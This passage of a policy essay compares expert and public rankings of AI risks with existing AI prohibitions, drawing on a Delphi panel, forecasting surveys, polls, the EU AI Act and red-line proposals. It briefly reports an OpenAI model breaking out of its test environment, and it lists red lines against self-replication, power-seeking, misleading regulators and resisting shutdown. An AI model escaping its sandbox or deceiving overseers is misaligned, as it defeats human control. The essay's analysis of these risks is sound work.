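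Even the study's own press release gives a different list. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, a psychologist who helped lead the study, lists the top priorities as AI cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failure. Governance failure is not in the top five on mean severity, and its chance of catastrophe was about 14%.

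### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including death, financial loss, environmental damage, discrimination, and harm to privacy and democracy. MIT FutureTech's published definitions told experts to rate a risk that could cause several of these harms at the highest level any of them reached. A risk that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic. The scale puts that loss at the same level as a million deaths, which in effect values each death at $100,000.

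Two experts could give the same 20% while picturing quite different events. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They tested the scale on six experts and adjusted it, but they think a proper fix would need a separate Delphi study of the scale. Fischhoff's index for energy technologies had the same problem.

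The researchers first set the threshold for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion, but they found in the trial run that some risks already did more damage than that every year, so they raised it to $100 billion. A loss of $50 billion now falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". They warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line, so the figure of 18 out of 24 is tentative.

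One panellist thought the question about unemployment was "severely flawed", according to PPC Land's trade press article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year each lose a year's work to AI, the $10 million loss counts as "substantial", even if everyone else is better off. This objection matters more for prohibitions than for most other uses of the ranking, because a ban also stops an activity's benefits and the experts rated only the harm.

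### Who did the rating?

The 272 experts rated severity only for the risks on which they claimed relevant knowledge, so each risk had a different group of possible raters, ranging from 163 people for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. If some groups tended to give higher ratings than others, the severity ranking partly reflects who rated each risk.

Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. They defend the design by arguing that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. That's a fair defence of the answers on each risk, but it doesn't help much with the comparisons between risks that make up a ranking.

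To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through professional networks or signed up through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried than those who don't. Only nine of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company. If Sjöberg is right that experts give lower ratings to risks they manage, a panel of engineers from those companies might have rated the hazards lower and perhaps ranked them differently.

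Another option is to ask superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, who often give extreme outcomes much lower odds than specialists do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from both groups for a tournament on threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. That result gives no reason to prefer either group, and it may not carry over to catastrophes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open how short-run accuracy relates to medium-run accuracy, which the institute hopes to learn once the questions about 2030 have resolved.

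### What worries the experts?

The Delphi team also asked all panelists, whatever their specialism, to choose from all 24 risks up to three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6% with "loss of consensus reality", in which people stop sharing a common set of facts. If all panelists had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them, so the most popular choice did only about twice as well as chance. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five on severity but not on this question.

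Overreliance and unsafe use rose from 20th place on severity to 8th. Saeri and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this sort of difference. Experts may pay more attention to a risk outside their own field than its severity deserves, perhaps because they hear about it in the news and in conversation, as everyone else does. They may also care about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second reason fits overreliance well, since none of the ten kinds of harm covers emotional dependence or weaker ties between people.

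We can't tell from the two results which explanation is right, because the questions differed in their wording, in who answered them and in whether the answer had to use the scale. Comparing the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance with everyone else could help. If the others picked overreliance just as often, salience would look like the more likely explanation. The data are public, so someone could try this.

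A minister who asks an adviser to name the three worst AI risks is asking for top concerns, and these may differ from the answer specialists would give after considering five levels of harm for each risk.

### Categories that nobody can ban

A highly ranked risk can still be a poor candidate for prohibition. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (quoted by Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). Competitive dynamics are harder for a government to forbid than the building of a particular weapon because they involve many separate decisions, most of them lawful. Power centralization raises the same difficulty.

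The categories also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the two categories ranked highest for catastrophe may partly reflect the same fear. "Weapons and cyberattacks" also covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an ordinary chatbot, and a ban that worked on the first could be useless against the second. Saeri and colleagues say that finer categories would have overburdened the panel, whose questionnaire was already very long.

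The study also didn't cover how well any particular measure would work. It estimates only how much harm there is to prevent, so a drafter would still need to know how much of that harm a ban would prevent.

### A second panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, participants estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. They most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponization.

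Both exercises rank cyberattacks at or near the top. They agree less about accidents, and much of that difference is probably due to their different thresholds for harm. A power grid failure could easily kill 50 people but would be very unlikely to kill a million, so accidents rank higher when the threshold is lower. A question about deaths and dollars also captures little of the harm from power centralization. In a separate LEAP question about democracy, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

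The two panels' estimates of the size of the danger are harder to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that the major harm event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives roughly a 16% chance of the event by that date. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, with a far higher threshold for deaths. However, the Delphi figure includes harms other than deaths and dollars. It is also a mean, whereas LEAP reports medians, and a few very worried people can raise a mean substantially. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.8%.

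The Delphi percentages are better evidence of what worries these experts than of how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them into an overall chance of catastrophe, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and they never asked the experts about the combined chance. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that 2% and 20% would meet.

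In a comment on Slattery's forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they wouldn't, AI might not have increased the dangers, and people might associate it with them only because it is becoming part of everything. The Delphi study has no figures for a world without AI to compare against.

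LEAP gives a partial answer, because its questions covered catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes only about 30% of the total danger to AI. So the experts distinguish AI from other dangers, although some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to separate from the other causes, which is close to Grilo's point.

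Opinions like these also go out of date quickly. In 2026 LEAP repeated a question from the summer of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had revised their views. The Delphi panel gave its last answers in November 2025, months before an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment.

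Members of the public answered LEAP's question about a major harm event too. Their estimate was 35%, a little over half the experts' figure.

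## What does the public fear from AI, and what would it ban?

In Germany, by contrast, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that 1,100 members of the public saw more risk in a set of possible futures than 119 academics who work on AI did.

### Seventy-one scenarios

The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely the scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they felt positive or negative about it overall. Participants answered on six-point scales, and the researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100.

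On average the public gave the scenarios a risk score of 35 and the academics gave them 19. The academics also saw more benefit (15 against −5) and thought the scenarios likelier on the whole. These are ten of the 71:

| Scenario | Risk: public | Risk: academics | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 78 | 68 | 91 |
| AI supervises our private life | 67 | 65 | 56 | 61 |
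| AI determines warfare | 66 | 72 | 24 | 40 |
| AI administers justice | 65 | 40 | −29 | −6 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 57 | 44 | 18 | −24 |
| AI writes news on its own | 50 | 70 | 56 | 81 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 46 | 13 | 30 | 47 |
| AI destroys humanity | 42 | 31 | −20 | −76 |
| AI favours certain groups of people | 38 | 62 | 13 | 67 |
| AI flies aircraft on its own | 37 | −13 | 25 | 45 |

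The public saw a good deal of risk in AI that flies aircraft or chooses medical treatments, while the academics saw little. But the academics worried more than the public about automated news and AI that favours some people over others. The two groups' disagreement about loss of control was mainly over whether it will happen.

Each participant saw only 15 scenarios, so about 25 academics and 230 lay people rated each one. A rough calculation from the published spread of answers suggests that the academics' average for a single scenario could be off by about 25 points either way. The 50-point gap on aircraft is almost certainly real, but the 13-point gap on the risk from loss of control could easily be due to chance. The gaps on courts and favouritism are borderline.

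The public and the academics agreed much more on the order of the scenarios than on the general level of danger. Across all 71 scenarios, the two groups' risk scores have a correlation of about 0.80 (also a new calculation from published figures). Both groups ranked criminal misuse first and warfare third, and five scenarios appear in both top tens. The public ranked loss of control 8th, and the academics ranked it 18th.

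The destruction of humanity ranked surprisingly low for an event that would kill everyone, at 28th for the public and 23rd for the academics. The scores aren't estimates of expected harm. People may have marked it down because they thought it unlikely, or they may have reacted quickly to a few words on a screen.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit counted towards a person's overall view of AI:

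*V* = *c* − *rR* + *bB*

Here *V* is how positive the person feels, *R* is perceived risk, *B* is perceived benefit and *c* is a constant. For the public, *r* was 0.36 and *b* was 0.70, so risk had about half the weight of benefit. For the academics, *r* was 0.20 and *b* was 0.62, so risk had about a third of the weight. If perceived risk were 10 points higher and perceived benefit the same, the predicted *V* would be 3.6 points lower for a member of the public and 2 points lower for an academic.

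That result comes from comparing people with one another, and it doesn't show that academics hardly care how dangerous an application is. When the researchers compared the average ratings for each scenario instead, the academics marked down riskier scenarios about as sharply as the public did (risk had a weight of 0.48 for academics and 0.50 for the public). The academics gave more weight to benefit (0.80 against 0.71), so they were more willing to accept a risk if they thought the application useful.

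### Which experts?

In the German study, the public was more worried about AI than experts were. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found the same pattern in US surveys from 2024, where 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The forecasting panel's answers on major harm events fit the more familiar picture of experts such as Hinton and Bengio warning a complacent public.

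Much of the contradiction probably comes from who each study counted as an expert. Brauner and colleagues recruited academics through their own contacts and through journals and conferences. Most were from Germany, and about half called themselves experts or recognized authorities. Members of the Delphi panel had to have worked on AI governance and risk. Someone who builds diagnostic software and someone who studies bioweapons can both be experts on AI, but they may judge its risks differently because they work on different problems.

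The German data are also older, coming mainly from early 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch and more than two years before the Delphi survey (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*).

Asking about personal risk may also have widened the gap. The public gave AI that "threatens my professional future" a risk score of 15, while the academics gave it −13, presumably because they expected to lose their jobs to AI later than most people. The public may have been right about its own risk. Saeri and colleagues report that the Delphi panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks.

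### The polls of autumn 2026

Several American polls were published in September 2026, after heavy news coverage of warnings about rogue AI agents. The one with the most striking headline, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The university ran the poll with its own schools of computing and business.

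When the same people were then asked to choose between two worries, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The public therefore seems less preoccupied with runaway machines than the headline suggests.

The poll also offered four options for what US companies should do. Only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

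In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both.

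Two other polls concerned superintelligence. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Earlier in September, the progressive news site Common Dreams published *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about a poll on a bill that would also ban superintelligence.

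### How far do wording and sponsors move the numbers?

Measured support for halting AI seems to depend a good deal on the question. Quinnipiac found 30% support for some kind of halt and Common Dreams reported 68%, within three weeks of each other. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose "slow down" as a milder option. Respondents in the 68% poll could only support or oppose a bill, and those who only wanted AI to slow down may well have supported it. The bill was also a package, so the 68% doesn't show how many voters would back the ban on superintelligence alone.

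The 68% support for banning superintelligence also looks odd next to Bryson Gillette's 58% opposition to building it. You would expect support for a ban to be the lower figure, since some people oppose things they wouldn't outlaw. The pause, the sponsors' names or the description of the bill may have attracted extra support, but we can't tell which without a poll that varies one of these at a time.

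Questions about extinction vary even more. In October 2025 Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, asked 1,413 people whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". Only 25% said yes, a third of Quinnipiac's 73%, but the two polls differ in almost every way. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they are concerned and tell Roy Morgan "no". The polls were also taken in different countries and a year apart, with alarming news in between.

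Different groups can respond differently even to identical wording. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the statement word for word. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

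In Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put the figure at 46%, although a sponsor with a cause might be expected to produce the more alarming number. Lowy offered only two answers, whereas the campaign may have included a neutral one, which would draw people away from both sides. The campaign's influence is easier to see in its report's prose, which says that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits just before giving the 46% figure.

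An experiment is a better test than any of these pairs because it gives different versions of a question to similar groups of people at the same time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 experiment on autonomous weapons, which Guterres calls absolutely unacceptable. 41% of Americans supported the weapons when the question described them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, compared with 61% when it described them as more effective and as protecting US soldiers.

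### More appetite for rules than for bans

People can worry about a use of AI without supporting a ban on it. Pollsters rarely ask which kinds of AI a government should outlaw, but *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes close. It surveyed AI researchers and the public about systems that could have experiences, such as feeling pain. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experiences, but only 31% agreed with an outright government ban, and 41% disagreed.

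Regulating conscious machines was far more popular than banning them. Two-thirds of the public wanted regulation immediately, while the researchers split almost evenly, with 41% for and 40% against. A clearer majority of the researchers, 66%, opposed a ban. The public was more restrictive than the researchers on both questions.

The same preference appears in other surveys. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, nearly three times the share who wanted companies to stop. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flights, which carry about a 1-in-30-million risk of death. Noetel (2026), who works on that survey, writes that nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory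 testing would increase their trust in AI. A standard as strict as aviation's might keep some systems off the market for years, but developers could still try to meet it.

People can be quite permissive even about weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents considered six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. People who thought AI beneficial were much more likely to support these uses. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, which the researchers did not expect. One possible reason is that people who think a technology is dangerous may not want their enemies to be the only ones who have it.

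The German participants in Brauner's study gave AI in warfare one of their highest risk scores and strongly disliked it. But people can fear and dislike a weapon and still want their own army to have it, so autonomous weapons may be a poor example of a ban that needs no argument.

### Work that people want to keep human

When drafters call a use of AI obviously unacceptable, they mean something closer to moral repugnance than to fear. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School define moral repugnance as the feeling that using AI for something is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations, first with AI as it is now and then with an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than a person. If people object because AI makes errors, they should drop that objection when they rate the better AI.

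Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with today's AI and 58% with an imagined AI that performed better. But people rejected AI as clergy, childcare workers and therapists however well it performed. Search Engine Journal reports that people had strong moral objections to automating about 12% of occupations and were ambivalent about another 42%.

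The figures for single occupations are less certain than those totals. The study collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, according to its abstract as reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). The study's examples of jobs where capable AI would meet moral objections include school psychologists and fraud examiners, but about 25 ratings per job is a weak basis for a law.

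The German public gave AI that administers justice a risk score of 65, just below the score for warfare, and an overall rating of −43, compared with −12 from the academics. Brauner's study didn't test whether people would accept an AI judge that made fewer mistakes, so people may object to bad judgments or to having a machine as the judge.

Small changes in an AI's role seem to affect how acceptable the public finds it. The German public liked AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, one of the few scenarios to which it gave a negative risk score. Keeping an old person company is quite different from replacing a therapist, but both involve an AI in an emotional relationship, and a ban on "AI in care work" would cover both.

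The public seems less flexible in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports two studies by another group of researchers. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the researchers' summary, which covers art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. People who objected morally to one of these tended to object to the others, so much so that a single underlying attitude best explained the answers. The researchers also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found more moral language about AI than about genetically modified food or vaccines.

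This is consistent with the Harvard result, because Friis and Riley compared jobs, which differ in how many people object to automating them, while the other researchers compared people, some of whom object to AI almost everywhere. Together the results suggest that a ban on AI therapists could draw support from a small group who dislike AI in general and a larger group who dislike it in this role. Better technology might reduce opposition to many other uses, but it probably wouldn't win over either group. However, the Harvard survey asked people to imagine a flawless AI therapist, which doesn't exist yet, and people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

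The repugnant jobs are a strange list when judged by expected harm. The nearest item in the Delphi study, overreliance and unsafe use, ranked 20th of 24 for severity, and AI clergy don't clearly fit under any item.

### Worry, priorities and votes

Quinnipiac's 73% measures prompted concern, because the interviewer names a danger and asks how much it worries the respondent. Almost half of the 73% said "somewhat", which is an easy answer to give. All the September polls described here named the danger in the question.

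Unprompted concern, meaning what people mention when nobody has suggested an answer, can differ considerably from prompted concern, as Earle and Lindell's open-ended questions about industrial sites showed. The evidence on AI is thin. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 US survey by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, in which extinction was not a prominent worry for most people, who were more concerned about concrete matters such as losing jobs. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a study of AI image generators in which people were aware of the risk to jobs but overlooked risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. Either finding could be out of date after the incidents of summer 2026. A polling company could check cheaply by asking "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" and recording the answers.

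Politicians care most about whether fears about AI influence votes. Just before the November midterm elections, Mousicos suggested that these fears could affect the result. Mousicos was guessing from the number of voters who opposed superintelligence, but opposition in a survey doesn't show that voters would give up a preferred policy on taxes or health care to act on it. Testing that would require an exit poll, or an experiment in which people choose between candidates who differ on AI and on other issues.

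In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% trusted neither party. A voter who wants AI under human control but sees no difference between the parties can't do much about it by voting. That could change if one party supported a ban and the other opposed it, but their voters might then stop agreeing with each other.

### Where the rankings differ in late 2026

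The public and experts share some of their main concerns about AI. Australian Security Magazine's *Two in three Australians worried about national security, ANU study finds* reports that people surveyed by the Australian National University's National Security College rated AI-enabled attacks as the most serious threat of the next decade. In July 2025, 77% called them serious, compared with 75% for a severe economic crisis and 73% for disinformation. A few months later, the Delphi panellists ranked weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern and disinformation third. In Germany, criminal misuse also ranked first among both the public and experts. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a pilot study of Germany and China, every Chinese participant who rated criminal misuse gave it the highest possible risk score, though the sample was small.

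The public and the Delphi panel also rank autonomous AI similarly. Most Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting alone, and the panel judged weapons and cyberattacks more likely to cause catastrophe than misalignment. The German academics of 2023 were far more sceptical that humans would lose control, so the public seems closer to the risk specialists than to AI researchers in general on this hazard.

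The public and experts differ more clearly on jobs. Protecting workers is near the top of Americans' priorities for AI policy, and the Safe AI Campaign lists jobs among Australians' main worries. Experts in the Delphi study did not rank inequality and unemployment among the five most severe risks, but did rank them among the more likely causes of catastrophe when assuming some mitigation.

Experts seem more worried than the public about who controls AI. The Delphi panel put power centralization in its top five risks for severity and second among its top concerns. In Germany, academics thought it likelier than the public did that an elite would influence AI (52 against 28). They also gave it a somewhat higher risk score, though that difference is within the margin of error. Americans may share this worry, as 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.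 The 64% who think AI is developing too fast may be reacting to what the Delphi panel called competitive dynamics. Neither question used the experts' categories, so the answers can't show how the public would rank them.

The public and experts differ most over AI in roles that call for judgment or care, such as judge, doctor or therapist. Many people object to these uses, while experts either see less danger in them or leave them off their lists of severe hazards. A list of bans based only on public opinion would probably still include AI-enabled attacks, because people fear them as much as experts do. It might also include AI therapists, which no expert panel has ranked near the top of its list of hazards.

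## Do present AI prohibitions cover the hazards experts rank highest?

The European Union's AI Act bans neither AI therapists nor AI-enabled attacks. Hacking is a crime throughout the EU, whatever tools the hacker uses, but the Act's list of bans does not stop a company from selling a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking.

### The EU's ten bans

The Act's bans are in Article 5, which had eight when the Act became law in 2024. Four came from the European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, and the European Parliament added the other four to its negotiating position in June 2023. Two more followed in 2026. This table matches each of the ten bans with the closest of the 24 risks in the Delphi study. The matches are judgements, and several bans would fit more than one risk.

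| What Article 5 bans | Who introduced it | Closest Delphi risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation of people's behaviour | Commission, 2021 | Fraud and manipulation |
| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Commission, 2021 | Fraud and manipulation |
| Social scoring | Commission, 2021 | Discrimination |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Commission, 2021 | Disinformation, surveillance and influence |
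| Predicting crime purely from a person's profile | Parliament, 2023 | Discrimination |
| Mass scraping of facial images for recognition databases | Parliament, 2023 | Loss of privacy |
| Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Parliament, 2023 | Loss of privacy |
| Using biometric data to infer sensitive traits, such as political opinions | Parliament, 2023 | Loss of privacy |
| Realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | Council and Parliament, 2026 | Fraud and manipulation |
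| Child sexual abuse material | Council, 2026 | Toxic content |

None of the ten prohibited practices falls under the five risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe. Live identification comes closest, because the panel's third most common top concern was a category that includes surveillance along with disinformation and influence. The bans on live identification and social scoring are also somewhat relevant to power centralization, since both practices would be useful to a government that wanted to hold on to power indefinitely. But such a government would have plenty of other methods, and the Act doesn't apply to national security.

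Article 5 doesn't match the public's fears well either. Of the scenarios the German public rated riskiest, it mainly covers AI that supervises private life. The Act excludes military uses, and it classes AI that helps judges as high-risk, so developers may sell it if they follow the rules.

Human rights law explains the list better. Randolph and Rotenberg trace UNESCO's stand against social scoring and mass surveillance partly to Michelle Bachelet, who as UN human rights chief in 2019 called for a prohibition on AI systems that fail to comply with international human rights norms. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, argues that red lines create no new obligations and only apply existing rights, such as privacy and equality, to AI. A drafter who starts from those rights will soon consider surveillance, profiling and manipulation,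 but may never consider a model that can find security flaws in a browser.

### How two bans joined the list in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that relaxed or delayed parts of the AI Act. The proposal contained no ban on sexual images, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council's ban covered AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nudes. Parliament added its own ban on intimate images made without consent.

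An international outcry broke out in January 2026, between those two dates, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the scandal prompted the bans.

The EU adopted the final text on 8 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* says the bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission published a proposal without them. The same package postponed until August 2028 the rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

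EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the legislators hurried and used the wrong process, since Article 112 of the Act already sets out how to revise the list of prohibitions. It also says that companies may still export systems the EU bans at home.

The bans cover a narrow subject, but their wording is useful as a model. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*, the ban covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that a company can break the ban by putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or by putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it.

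That second route covers general-purpose models that their developers did not intend for undressing people in images. It works much like risk management, because a developer who takes reasonable precautions may keep selling the model. Legislators could write a nearly identical clause for models that help people make biological weapons, but Article 5 does not contain one.

### Twenty jurisdictions

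Other countries have left similar gaps. In the summer of 2026, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reviewed rules relevant to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They covered the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. None of the twenty is home to a company that trains frontier models.

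The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability (something a system is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way) and 13 forbid a harmful outcome, whatever caused it. Use prohibitions outnumber capability prohibitions by nearly four to one overall. The gap is wider in binding law, because about half of the use prohibitions are binding (roughly 45) but only a fifth of the capability prohibitions are (roughly 5).

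Schwab and colleagues then compared the prohibitions with the six domains that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says came up in every one of its workshops:

| Domain | What the twenty jurisdictions prohibit |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One prohibition |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | None |
| Loss of control | A small group, nearly three-quarters of it in the United Arab Emirates |
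| Mass manipulation | Well covered |
| Children's safety | Well covered |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Outside the study |

The domains with the least coverage are close to the two risks that the Delphi panel thought most likely to cause a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

More prohibitions address loss of control, but they have little in common. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for a switch that stops a system in real time. India's guidelines require a person to approve critical actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when a developer should not proceed. Schwab and colleagues found no threshold or trigger that any two of these share, so negotiators would have almost no common national practice on which to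 base a treaty.

The same governments are much more willing to call for assessments of these dangers. The study found 11 provisions on assessing the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 11 on loss of control and 21 on various cyber risks. Many of these provisions are voluntary or bind only the government, but they show that officials are aware of the hazards.

Many of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. Of the 127, 56% don't specify how anyone would detect a breach. Only 14% of the rest, or about eight prohibitions, identify a monitor other than the party that has to obey the rule. Absolute bans, the strictest rules, lack a means of detection most often (27 of 39).

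A count of zero doesn't mean that AI-assisted hacking is legal in these places. Using a chatbot to make nerve gas or rob a bank already breaks ordinary criminal law almost everywhere, but these places have no rule for the developer whose model helped. The study leaves out defence and national security, where there may be some relevant rules, and the United States and China, which build most of the strongest models. California's SB 53, probably the best-known American law on catastrophic AI risk, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

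### Lists that name the catastrophes

Proposals that haven't become law are very different from present prohibitions. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries agreed in Beijing on five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also says that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines. All five are about what an AI system does or can do. The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within these limits, for instance through tests or mathematical guarantees.

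Six of the Global Call's ten examples concern uses: AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, human impersonation, harm to children and superhuman persuasion of large populations. The other four concern behaviour: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down. Some of these are less absolute than they sound. For example, the cyber prohibition would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a company could presumably still release one to a small group of testers.

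Governments have made one narrow promise in this area. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political statement with no procedure for checking whether either country keeps to it.

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The next table compares it and the other lists with the five risks the Delphi panel rated most severe. It also includes misalignment, because its estimated chance of catastrophe is high. "Yes" means that a list directly names a major form of the risk, and "partly" means that it covers one narrow form or one contributing cause. These ratings are again judgements.

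| List | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misalignment | Power centralization | Competitive dynamics | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
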